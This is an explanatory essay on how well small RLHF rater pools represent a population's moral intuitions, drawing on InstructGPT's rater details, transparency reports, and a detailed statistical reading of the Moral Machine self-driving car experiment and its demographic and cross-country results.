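# How well small rater pools represent a population's moral intuitions

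## What a rater pool is and what it means for one to represent a population

Developers often want an AI system to respect what people find acceptable, and they usually find out what that is by paying some people to judge examples. A *rater* is a person whose judgements a developer uses to train or evaluate an AI system, and a *rater pool* is all the raters for one system or dataset. Pools tend to have between a few dozen and a few thousand people. Far more people use the finished system, so each pool stands in for a *target population*, whether or not anyone planned it. The target population is the people whose values the pool ought to represent, such as the adults of one country.

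Substituting a pool for a population needs the most care when the judgements are moral. A *moral intuition* is a person's immediate judgement of a case, given without stated reasons, such as that an answer is cruel or that a child's life should come before an adult's. People differ in these intuitions, and a small pool can differ from its population for two separate reasons. *Sampling error* is the chance difference between a randomly drawn pool and its population, and it shrinks as the pool grows. *Selection bias* arises because the people who answer are unlike those who do not, and a bigger pool does not correct it.

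### From a rater's choice to a system's behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT from its earlier language model, GPT-3.

Raters first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the language model to imitate those answers. Next, the raters see several of the model's answers to a single prompt (between four and nine, for InstructGPT) and rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The developer uses these pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and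 a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

A reward model represents disagreement among raters as a difference in reward between answers. It gives each answer A a reward r(A). For each pair in which a rater preferred A to B, the training loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As a result, r(A) − r(B) estimates the log odds that a rater will prefer A to B. The difference is large if nearly everyone prefers A and zero if raters split evenly.

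That is how it works when the training data includes the split. But most InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by a single contractor to save money, so a division of opinion could reach the reward model only through similar prompts that happened to go to different people. The last training step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model was extending the pool's preferences to cases that nobody in the pool had judged. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they still depend on the pool's judgements.

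The model also reflects the preferences of people other than the raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The instructions told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

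### Who sits in the pools

That group was about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, two suppliers of freelance labour. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary demographic survey, and their makeup probably doesn't match the adult population of any country. Around three quarters of the 19 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

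How OpenAI chose its labelers matters as much as their demographics. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test and selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This is a sensible way to get careful work, but it builds in selection bias because candidates whose moral sense differed from the researchers' were less likely to be chosen.

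Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which raters they used. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. A separate set of contractors, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The pool's preferences therefore carried over to other people, which is evidence in favour of small pools. But those people came from the same vendors, and both groups were mostly judging which of two answers did the job better. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and we can't tell from that figure how the rest of the world would have judged the remaining 27%.

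Anthropic's early pool was of a similar kind. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about their raters, puts the early pools that came with such details at 30 to 40 people. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States; 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had degrees. (Chalkidis also has 53% of the InstructGPT raters living in Southeast Asia. In OpenAI's own table that is the share of the 19 respondents who gave Southeast Asian as their ethnicity.)

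Pools that researchers assemble to evaluate systems are easier to inspect, and some are larger. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters pick the preferable action in everyday scenarios, but only ten saw each scenario, so one person changing sides moves that scenario's result by ten percentage points. Raters' inclination to choose actions that show a given trait was similar across the recorded demographic groups, which suggests that a pool's make-up may not matter much for some questions. The paper still recommends a larger sample and a wider range of cultures. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had 61 people compare humans' and three language models' proposals for resolving moral dilemmas. All 61 had degrees, and although they came from ten countries, 50 were British, American, Canadian or Australian.

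Outsiders know much less about the raters for the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026. Chalkidis reviewed the documentation of six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and found that nearly all the useful detail dated from 2022 and 2023. For the recent models, there was nothing on how many raters took part or who they were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and new companies in the index, but Wan and colleagues also list companies that had stopped publishing facts they used to publish. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

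According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Anthropic gets human-generated data from internal teams and outside vendors and treats further details as proprietary. It scored zero on the indicators for naming its sources, publishing its instructions to workers, and disclosing workers' pay, location and protections, though the graders credited it with publishing a good deal about protections. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's instructions to workers as "Not disclosed". Nobody can check from these disclosures whether the raters resemble any population.

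Human comparisons are also no longer the only training signal. Meta acknowledged that models had generated most of its training data, in documentation for Llama 3 quoted by Chalkidis. Anthropic relies partly on a written statement of principles, *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the document has "a crucial role" in training. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses, whereas an older pipeline would have relied on human feedback alone.

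This does not remove the question of representation. The published constitution credits five named people, several Claude models and many unnamed contributors. They are not a sample of any population and do not claim to be, so the principles need a different justification from a survey's. Raters are also still used. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps copies of company policies, reproduces a clause from the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, in which Anthropic describes workers on data platforms who help improve its models by selecting preferred outputs. The companies have not disclosed how much of a current model's behaviour comes from the raters and how much from the principles.

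### Four standards of representation

Suppose that a pool of raters compares two answers to a morally loaded prompt, and 70% prefer answer A, but only 55% of all adults in the country would prefer A if they made the same comparison. Whether the pool represents the country depends on what "represent" means, and it could mean at least four things.

**Direction.** The pool and the population favour the same option. Here they do, so the pool passes.

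**Strength** requires the pool's share to be close to the population's share. This pool fails because it is off by 15 percentage points. In RLHF, the pool's 70 to 30 split corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, while the country's 55 to 45 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.20. A reward model trained on this pool would therefore represent the preference for A as roughly four times as strong, on the reward scale, as it is in the country. When A competes with some other good, that may be enough to make the model favor the wrong one.

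When opinion is close to evenly split, a pool can nearly match the population in strength but differ in direction. If 49% of the pool and 51% of the population judge an act wrong, the two differ by only two percentage points, but their majorities are on opposite sides.

A pool represents the **spread** of a population's views if it contains the full range, including minority views, in about the right proportions and among the right people. Suppose 55% of a country prefers A and 45% prefers B. The 45% might be scattered evenly through the country, or they might include nearly everyone in one region or religious community, and a pool could match the 55/45 split in both cases without revealing which is true. Ouyang and colleagues raised a version of this worry, suggesting that when a text mostly affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more than they would in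 an average.

Under the **decision** standard, a pool represents a population if it leads to the decision the population would reach. This standard requires an *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns many people's answers into one decision or one model. Under simple majority, the pool in the example, with 70% for A, and the country, with 55%, both choose A, and with two options this standard is the same as the first. Under a rule that requires two thirds, the pool adopts A and the country does not. Whether the two agree therefore depends on the choice of rule, which has nothing to do with the raters.

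None of these standards is right for every use. A developer settling one yes-or-no policy may need only the direction, or the decision under a rule that people accept. For a system that talks with members of every group about contested matters, I think the pool should at least capture the spread, which is the hardest of the four to get from 40 people.

Most efforts at representation try to secure demographic resemblance, which is a means to the four standards rather than one of them. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, call rater pools "typically convenience samples", meaning whoever was easy to recruit. They correct for this by picking a panel that matches American adults on age, religion, education and other traits, each taken separately. How well such matching serves the four standards depends on how closely people's moral views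 follow the matched traits.

A rater's answer may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up answers on the spot to questions they have no settled view on. When the researchers removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority judgment on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They did not survey the public, so the results don't show which majority was closer to the public's view.

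### The car with failed brakes

Testing a pool against any of the four standards requires knowing what the population thinks, and almost nobody knows that for the prompts that raters see. Researchers have therefore turned to a question that a great many people have answered, which is what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. If it carries straight on, it kills the people on the crossing ahead, and if it swerves, it kills someone else, perhaps its own passengers. The question is based on the trolley problem, a philosophers' thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley from a larger group of people onto a smaller one. It is usually posed as a *forced choice*, which offers two outcomes and no option to treat them as equal.

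The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of people in 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should spare. It is useful here because so many people in so many places answered the same kinds of question. A researcher can sample 40 answers and measure how much they differ from the rest, or test how well one country's answers would have represented another's. Commercial rater data allow neither comparison, because the raters are anonymous and most items may have had only one rater.

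The self-driving car dilemmas are one narrow kind of moral question. Strangers will die, the outcomes are certain, and the respondent can neither ask for more information nor refuse. Very little of a language-model rater's work looks like that. Nearly half of the prompts behind Ouyang and colleagues' reward model asked for a piece of writing, and the raters' moral judgments concerned such things as whether an answer gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected group. People who agree about sparing a child over an adult may well disagree about how frankly a chatbot should discuss suicide, and the reverse is just as possible. So a pool that matches the population on the car dilemmas may not match it on the questions that language-model raters face.

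## How the Moral Machine turned forced choices into measured preferences

The Moral Machine opened in June 2016 as an English-language website, and its makers added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results, based on an analysis of 39.61 million decisions. According to the accepted manuscript, more than 2.3 million people made those decisions, an average of about 17 each.

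Each decision is a single click, and respondents give no reasons. To turn these clicks into a measure of how strongly people prefer, for example, to spare the young, the researchers needed a particular experimental design and a particular kind of average, and the meaning of the final number depends on both.

### One session on the website

A visitor to the site saw two pictures of the same brake failure, one with the car staying on course and one with it swerving. In one example from Awad and colleagues, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" with a forced choice, clicking one of the two pictures.

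The software filled each group with one to five characters drawn from 20 types. These included ordinary men, women, boys and girls, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, executives and athletes of both sexes, a dog and a cat. Visitors saw the characters as small icons and could press a button for a written description.

Each session presented 13 dilemmas. At the end, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with those of other users, and let them share the summary on social networks. From October 2016, it also offered a survey on topics such as age, income and religion, which 492,921 people completed.

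Awad and colleagues wanted to measure nine preferences. Six concern the characters themselves, and every session had two dilemmas on each of these six, plus one completely random dilemma. Their supplement describes how the software built each kind of match-up and how many different ones it could produce.

| Attribute | Who stands on the two sides | Possible match-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
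| Number | A group against the same group plus one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same gender | 461 |
| Social status | Characters of lower perceived status against higher | 58,547 |
| Fitness | Less fit characters against fitter ones of the same gender | 461 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |

The other three attributes describe the situation: whether a group dies if the car stays on course or if it swerves, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. The software randomly varied all three in every dilemma on the six character attributes, so a single click on an age dilemma could also provide information about swerving, passengers or the law.

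"Young" in this experiment means "younger". The age dilemmas set children against adults, children against elderly people, or adults against elderly people. The preference for the young is an average over all three comparisons, so it is not purely a preference for children.

### Twenty-six million possible dilemmas

The six kinds of match-up include 1,421,927 match-ups in total. Each can occur in 18 situations (two options for which group dies if the car does nothing, three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and three states of the crossing signals), which makes 25,594,686 possible dilemmas. Awad and colleagues argued that so many combinations require a larger sample than conventional data collection can supply. They also wanted to compare countries. They wrote that recruiting nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and that testing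 nine attributes in each sample "would verge on impossible". So they built a "serious game" and hoped that it would go viral. As a result, their sample consisted of people who had chosen to take part.

Estimating an attribute's average effect does not require answers to all 26 million possible dilemmas. About 21 million of them, more than 80%, concern the number of characters. Visitors gave only about 6.1 million answers to dilemmas of that kind, so well over half of those dilemmas never came up. Age has only 8,298 possible dilemmas, and if it received its two-thirteenths of all decisions, each one drew more than 700 answers on average. Awad and colleagues could still report a precise average for both attributes because their method pools answers across dilemmas. A few thousand answers, spread at random over the possible dilemmas, would already give a usable estimate of an average effect.

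Comparing many countries at once takes an enormous number of answers, and so does studying rare combinations. But the country analysis included every country with at least 100 respondents, and the smallest sample had 101 people. For the countries with the fewest respondents, the largest survey of its kind therefore had samples no bigger than many rater pools.

### The average marginal component effect

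Awad and colleagues used *conjoint analysis*, a method in which respondents choose between profiles (two election candidates, say) whose attributes the researcher varies independently. Its main output is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the difference that one attribute makes to the probability that respondents spare a group, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, the formula is:

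AMCE(young) = Σ_c [ P(spared | young, c) − P(spared | old, c) ] × p(c)

Here c is a combination of the group's other attributes and all the attributes of the group it faces. The weight p(c) is the share of dilemmas with that combination, and Σ_c is the sum over all combinations.

In an invented example with only two attributes, half the dilemmas put a young group on the crossing and an old group in the car, and visitors spare the young group 80% of the time. In the other half, the groups swap places, and visitors spare the young group 70% of the time. Young pedestrians then survive in 80% of their dilemmas and old pedestrians in 30%, a difference of 50 points. Young passengers survive in 70% and old passengers in 20%, also a difference of 50 points, so the AMCE for youth is 0.50. Pedestrians survive in 55% of dilemmas on average and passengers in 45%, so the AMCE for being a pedestrian is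 0.10.

Real data have far more combinations, but random assignment makes younger and older groups alike on average in everything except age. In the simplest case, the formula then becomes the share of younger groups that visitors spared minus the share of older groups they spared. Awad and colleagues calculated this difference with a linear regression, which gives the same answer.

When the two sides of every dilemma differ on the attribute, the AMCE converts directly into a percentage of choices. Visitors must spare exactly one side, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the AMCE is d, then

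P(young) + P(old) = 1 and P(young) − P(old) = d, so P(young) = (1 + d)/2.

The published AMCE for age is 0.49, so visitors spared the younger side in (1 + 0.49)/2, or about 74.5%, of choices. If a developer trained a reward model like the one behind InstructGPT on choices that split this way, it would learn a reward gap of log(0.745/0.255), or about 1.07, in favour of the young. The share of people who usually favour the young could differ from 74.5%, which is a share of choices.

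Not every difference in probability in the article can be converted into a share of choices. Awad and colleagues report that the probability of sparing a girl is 0.15 higher than the probability of sparing an adult man or woman. That figure comes from the fully random dilemmas, where the girl and the adult are each set against many kinds of characters and rarely against each other, so it does not mean that visitors chose a girl over an adult 57.5% of the time.

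### What the average takes for granted

An AMCE has a causal meaning only if certain assumptions hold, and Awad and colleagues tested several of them. One is that a visitor's answer does not depend on the dilemmas that came before it. They calculated the AMCEs separately for each of the thirteen dilemmas in a session and found only small differences and no reversals. They found the same when they compared groups on the left of the screen with groups on the right.

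The software also has to assign attributes at random, but it couldn't assign jaywalking to passengers. Comparing all passengers with all pedestrians would have mixed the effect of sitting in the car with the effect of crossing on red. Awad and colleagues therefore measured the preference for pedestrians over passengers only in dilemmas without crossing signals, and the preference for the law-abiding only in dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Because dilemmas without signals came up more often than the others, they also reweighted the answers for the remaining attributes.

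The weights p(c) are harder to repair because they come from the software, not from how often each kind of accident happens. Any species dilemma can put the animals in the vehicle, so the averages include self-driving cars carrying only cats. The cars also recognise everyone, including criminals, with complete certainty, and anyone they hit dies. Awad and colleagues called these certainties "technologically unrealistic" and said they needed them to keep the project tractable. The AMCE still fairly summarises what visitors chose in the experiment. But the figure of 0.49 would not show whether the preference for youth is much weaker in an ordinary collision between a car and one middle-aged cyclist.

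The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the designers paired. In the main data, a young group always faces an older one. The makers later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, and left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimated that giving such dilemmas equal weight would have halved the AMCEs for species, age, fitness, status and gender. For age, when both groups are young, one is spared and the other is not, so young groups are spared exactly half the time whatever visitors think about age. The same holds for old groups when both are old. Averaging 74.5% with 50% gives 62.25% for the young, and averaging 25.5% with 50% gives 37.75% for the old. The AMCE falls from 0.49 to 0.245, although nobody's opinion has changed. Anyone who compares a rater pool's AMCE with the Moral Machine's needs to use the same mix of dilemmas,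 or any difference may partly reflect the mix.

### The worldwide results

Worldwide, visitors' three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, in that order. The text gives a figure only for age, 0.49. Since species and number rank above age in the chart, visitors must have favoured the humans and the larger group in more than about three quarters of the choices on those attributes.

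The next preferences in the ranking are for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, fit people, and women. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers ranks eighth of the nine. The weakest preference is for staying on course over swerving, with an AMCE of 0.06, which means that visitors kept the car on course in 53% of cases and made it swerve in 47%.

In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote that the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course "seem too weak to be fully relevant for policy debates". The version that *Nature* published omits this sentence, but the 53 to 47 split does seem too weak to serve as a public mandate. Near-ties like this one are still some of the most useful results for judging rater pools, because they are where a pool is most likely to get the direction of a preference wrong.

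The preference for sparing humans over animals, the strongest of the nine, holds on average but not for every kind of human in every context. Visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared the criminal less often than the dog. Only the cat ranked lower than the criminal, with a probability of survival 0.16 below an adult's.

Awad and colleagues concluded that they had possibly underestimated some of these effects, because visitors who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than visitors who relied on the icons. Some visitors may have failed to recognise an icon, which would have weakened the measured preferences. But people who open a description may also have firmer preferences to begin with, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because visitors chose for themselves whether to open it.

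### The German rules

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the only official guidance at the time, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). This report, published that June by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, set out 20 rules for automated driving. The country's transport minister had appointed the commission, whose 14 members included legal scholars, ethicists, two car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop. It was also a small group making moral judgements that would affect a whole country, but it reached its rules by deliberation and gave reasons for them.

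Visitors to the Moral Machine agreed with Rule 7, which gives human life top priority in unavoidable accidents and requires cars, as far as the technology allows, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. This contradicts the survey's third-strongest preference, for sparing the young, as well as its weaker preferences for sparing women and fit people. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car first sacrifices a child, but they did not conclude that the rule was wrong.

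Rule 9 is less clear about numbers. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Ethics Commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, reasoning that if a rule lowers the risk for everyone equally and nobody knows in advance who will be harmed, it is in the interest even of those it later harms. But the commission rejected sacrificing one particular person to save several others. Its members could not fully agree on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger, and they asked for more research.

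Awad and colleagues interpret the survey as showing strong public agreement with programming cars to save more people. This is reasonable, but their dilemmas differ somewhat from the question the commission considered. A visitor sees two specific groups and picks one to die. A visitor who saves the larger group may support a general rule that lowers everyone's risk, or may be willing to sacrifice the particular people in the smaller group, which the commission ruled out. The comparison is also between a worldwide average and one country's rules.

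Germany kept the ban on personal distinctions when it legislated. The act it passed in July 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, when lives are unavoidably at risk on both sides, does not weigh them by personal characteristics. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) pointed out that the act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing legally. (Lütge had sat on the commission.) They thought it plausible that the act follows the commission in refusing to trade lives by number, but wanted the law to be explicit. German cars therefore may not act on the visitors' preference for sparing the young, and it is unclear whether they may act on the fourth-strongest preference, for sparing the law-abiding.

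The conflict over age does not show that the survey measured opinion badly. The commission based its ban on the equal dignity of persons, and it would have had the same grounds if 95% of the world had preferred to spare the young. Because a rater pool can at best report what a population thinks, even a perfectly representative one would have produced the same conflict.

### What a standard error of 0.0008 measures

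The AMCE for age has a standard error of 0.0008, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.488 to 0.492. Awad and colleagues left such intervals off their chart because they were too narrow to matter. The standard error for staying on course is 0.0004, so although the split between staying and swerving is close to even, sampling error can't explain the lean towards staying.

A standard error estimates the typical size of the sampling error, taking into account that one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the 6.1 million or so answers to age dilemmas had each come from a different person and counted equally, the standard error would have been about 0.00035. The published figure is more than twice as large, presumably because most visitors answered several dilemmas and because of the reweighting for crossing signals. The number of decisions therefore makes the survey look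 bigger than it is. A few enthusiasts could also have pulled the averages towards their own views by playing many sessions, so Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each user's first complete session. They found effects of similar size in the same direction.

None of this measures selection bias. The statistical framework assumes a random sample of some population, but the Moral Machine's visitors were not a random sample of any country's adults. About 70% of them were men. The standard error also doesn't reflect the wording of the question, the lack of an option to treat people equally, or the designers' choice of which groups to set against each other. As the halved AMCE for age illustrates, a different and equally defensible set of dilemmas could have moved the estimate by about 0.245, roughly 300 times its standard error.

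## How preferences differ by demographic group and by country

The worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for age is an average over very different people. If men and women, or Mexicans and Chinese, have different priorities, then a small pool's error depends partly on whom the developer happened to hire. Awad and colleagues judged the demographic differences "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers" and the country differences substantial, but on a common scale the two are much closer in size than those judgments suggest.

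### Six characteristics of half a million respondents

The evidence on demographic groups comes from the 492,921 people who filled in the site's optional survey. Awad and colleagues used their answers about age, education, gender, income, political views and religiosity.

One analysis split the respondents on each characteristic and calculated the AMCEs for each group. For age, politics and religion, it compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. For income, it compared people earning more than $80,000 a year with people earning less than $10,000, and for education, it compared people with graduate degrees with people who had a high-school education, vocational training or less. All nine preferences pointed the same way in every group. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

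Splits of this kind can mislead because the characteristics are correlated. Women in the sample were more likely to be young, so an apparent effect of gender could be due to age. Awad and colleagues also ran regressions that included all six characteristics at once. The outcome was whether the respondent chose the generally preferred side, such as the fitter characters in a fitness dilemma.

Every effect was below 0.1, and the largest were for gender and religiosity. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters and 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. Respondents who were one standard deviation more religious were more inclined to spare humans (by 0.09) and pedestrians (by 0.06), and less inclined to spare the law-abiding (by 0.08) and the fit (by 0.06).

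Awad and colleagues noted a weakness in the figures for religion and politics. Respondents took the survey after the dilemmas, and deciding who should die in thirteen scenarios may have slightly changed how they described their beliefs. Their answers about age and gender are less likely to have been affected.

### Checking the unit

Awad and colleagues wrote in their manuscript that men are "0.06 percentage point" less inclined to spare women, which would be a difference of about one choice in 1,700. Their supplement shows that the difference should be six percentage points. The outcome in the regression is either 0 or 1, so in an ordinary linear regression, which they used for the AMCEs, a coefficient of 0.06 is a difference of 0.06 in probability.

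The sample size supports the same conclusion. Each session contained two gender dilemmas, so the regression for gender used just under a million answers. At that size, chance alone typically moves the difference between men and women by about 0.1 of a percentage point, so nobody would have picked out an effect of 0.06 of a point as one of the most notable in the data.

The effects are differences in the share of choices, so they also need doubling before anyone can compare them with AMCEs. If women spared the female side in 60% of choices and men did so in 54%, the AMCE would be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 among women and 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 among men, so a gap of 0.06 in the share becomes a gap of 0.12 in the AMCE.

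The ceiling of 0.1 also depends on the unit the researchers chose for each characteristic. The effect for gender is the whole difference between the two groups, while the effect for religiosity is for one standard deviation, so two people who are two standard deviations apart would differ by 18 percentage points in how often they spare humans over pets.

### Small gaps between groups, large disagreements within them

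A six-point gap between men and women still allows much disagreement within each gender. Suppose that 57% of women and 51% of men would spare the woman in some dilemma. The chance that a randomly chosen woman and man disagree is 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.43 × 0.51, or 49.9%. Two women disagree 49.0% of the time and two men 50.0%. A man and a woman are therefore about as likely to disagree as two people of the same gender, and gender accounts for only about 0.4% of the variance in choices.

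Awad and colleagues' finding that no group reverses a preference is about group averages. About a quarter of all choices on age favored the older side, and the people who made them must come from groups that prefer the young on average. These six characteristics mostly don't explain why those people differ from the majority.

This is partly good news for developers, because using a pool that is 70% male to represent a population that is half male would misstate the share of choices that spare women by only 1.2 percentage points (a fifth of the raters times the six-point gender gap). For the same reason, though, matching a panel to the census on gender or age would improve it little, and would not ensure that it contains the right proportion of people who reject the majority's view. Whether the same holds for raters of language models has to be judged from separate evidence.

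Small effects can add up when a pool is skewed on several traits at once. If the effects add, as the regression assumes, a man who is two standard deviations more religious than a given woman is 27 points more likely to spare humans over pets, 9 from gender and 18 from religion. A pool of secular women and a pool of devout men would both prefer to spare the humans, but reward models trained on their ratings would learn quite different strengths of preference.

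### Sorting 130 countries into three groups

Awad and colleagues located visitors by their internet addresses and calculated nine AMCEs for each of 130 countries and territories. The samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, so the estimates from the smallest samples are noisy.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the countries by *hierarchical clustering*. They standardized each of the nine AMCEs by subtracting its average across countries and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between two countries is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. The algorithm starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation inside groups, until one group is left. The resulting tree has three large branches near its top.

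The *Western* cluster contains North America and many European countries. It has one smaller branch of Protestant and Scandinavian countries and another of English-speaking ones. The *Eastern* cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The *Southern* cluster contains most of Latin America, France, and some territories with French links.

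The clusters differ most clearly in these ways:

| Preference | How the clusters compare |
|---|---|
| Young over old | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, strongest in the Southern |
| Higher status over lower | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, strongest in the Southern |
| Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | Strongest in the Southern cluster |
| Fit over less fit | Strongest in the Southern cluster |
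| Staying on course over swerving | Strongest in the Western cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | About equal in all three |
| Law-abiding over jaywalking | About equal in all three |

Standardising was a reasonable choice, but it gives every attribute the same weight, including the preference for staying on course, on which countries differ by less than 0.1. Two countries can therefore fall in different clusters partly because of differences that would change very few decisions. The clusters show that countries have different profiles of preferences, but the AMCEs are needed to judge how much those differences matter in practice.

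To test whether the pattern was an accident of the method, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a chart of national values based on long-running international surveys. Labeling each cluster with its most common cultural group gives about 59% of the countries the right label, far more than in any of 1,000 random groupings. But the match is loose, with Vietnam and Tunisia in the same cluster as the United States and the United Kingdom, and Brazil in the same one as Poland and Russia.

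Language doesn't seem to explain the clusters either. Spain falls among its European neighbours, away from Spanish-speaking Latin America. Awad and colleagues also found nearly the same clusters, with some changes among the French-linked countries, when they used only answers from visitors who judged by the pictures without opening the written description.

### What goes with the differences between countries

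A country's answers are related to other facts about it. Awad and colleagues measured these relationships with rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the countries in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

The strongest of these relationships involve *individualism*, the degree to which a culture expects people to look after themselves and their immediate families rather than a wider group. Visitors from individualistic countries showed stronger preferences for sparing humans, the larger group and the young, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.50. Awad and colleagues connect the weaker preference for youth in collectivist countries with respect for older members of the community. (The individualism index itself rests largely on surveys of IBM employees, which is a narrow base for describing a nation.)

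Visitors in countries with stronger rule of law, as measured by the World Bank, were less willing to spare jaywalkers. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in the AMCE for sparing the law-abiding. Wealth showed a similar relationship. Countries therefore differ in how strongly they favour the law-abiding, even though the averages for the three clusters are about equal.

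Countries with greater income inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Perhaps people who live with inequality come to accept it. But Awad and colleagues raise the possibility in their supplement that well-off people were over-represented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries. The correlation would then reflect who visited the site rather than how a society shapes moral views. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival were better relative to men's.

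The further a country is from the United States in its general values, the further its answers about cars tend to be from American ones. This is the most useful correlation for anyone hiring American raters. Awad and colleagues calculated how far each country's nine AMCEs lay from the American ones, and found a correlation of 0.49 between that distance and an index of cultural distance built from the World Values Survey. But in a regression on 65 countries, cultural distance and physical distance together explained only 18% of the variation, so a developer couldn't use cultural distance to predict one country's answers with much confidence.

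A developer also cannot predict a country's whole profile from one preference. Across countries, the preference for the young correlates at 0.65 with the preference for the larger group, but almost not at all with the preference for humans over pets. Most of the other pairs are also nearly unrelated. A team that found its American pool favoured the young too strongly to represent another country would still not know whether to adjust the pool's preference for humans over pets.

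### Four countries on a scale from 0 to 1

Many people meet these country results on the Moral Machine's public portal, which gives each country a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used the scores for four countries as a benchmark for language models that decide whom a robot should help first. They also traced how the portal calculates them:

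score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

A score of 0 therefore means the weakest preference among the 117 countries on the portal, not indifference or a reversed preference. Japan scores 0.00 on sparing the larger group, but its AMCE is 0.374, so Japanese visitors still spared the larger group in about 69% of choices. On average, visitors from all 130 countries in the open data preferred to spare the larger group, the young and people of higher status. A score of 0.5 is the midpoint between the two extremes, not the median country as Ng and Kasneci call it, so most countries could lie on one side of it.

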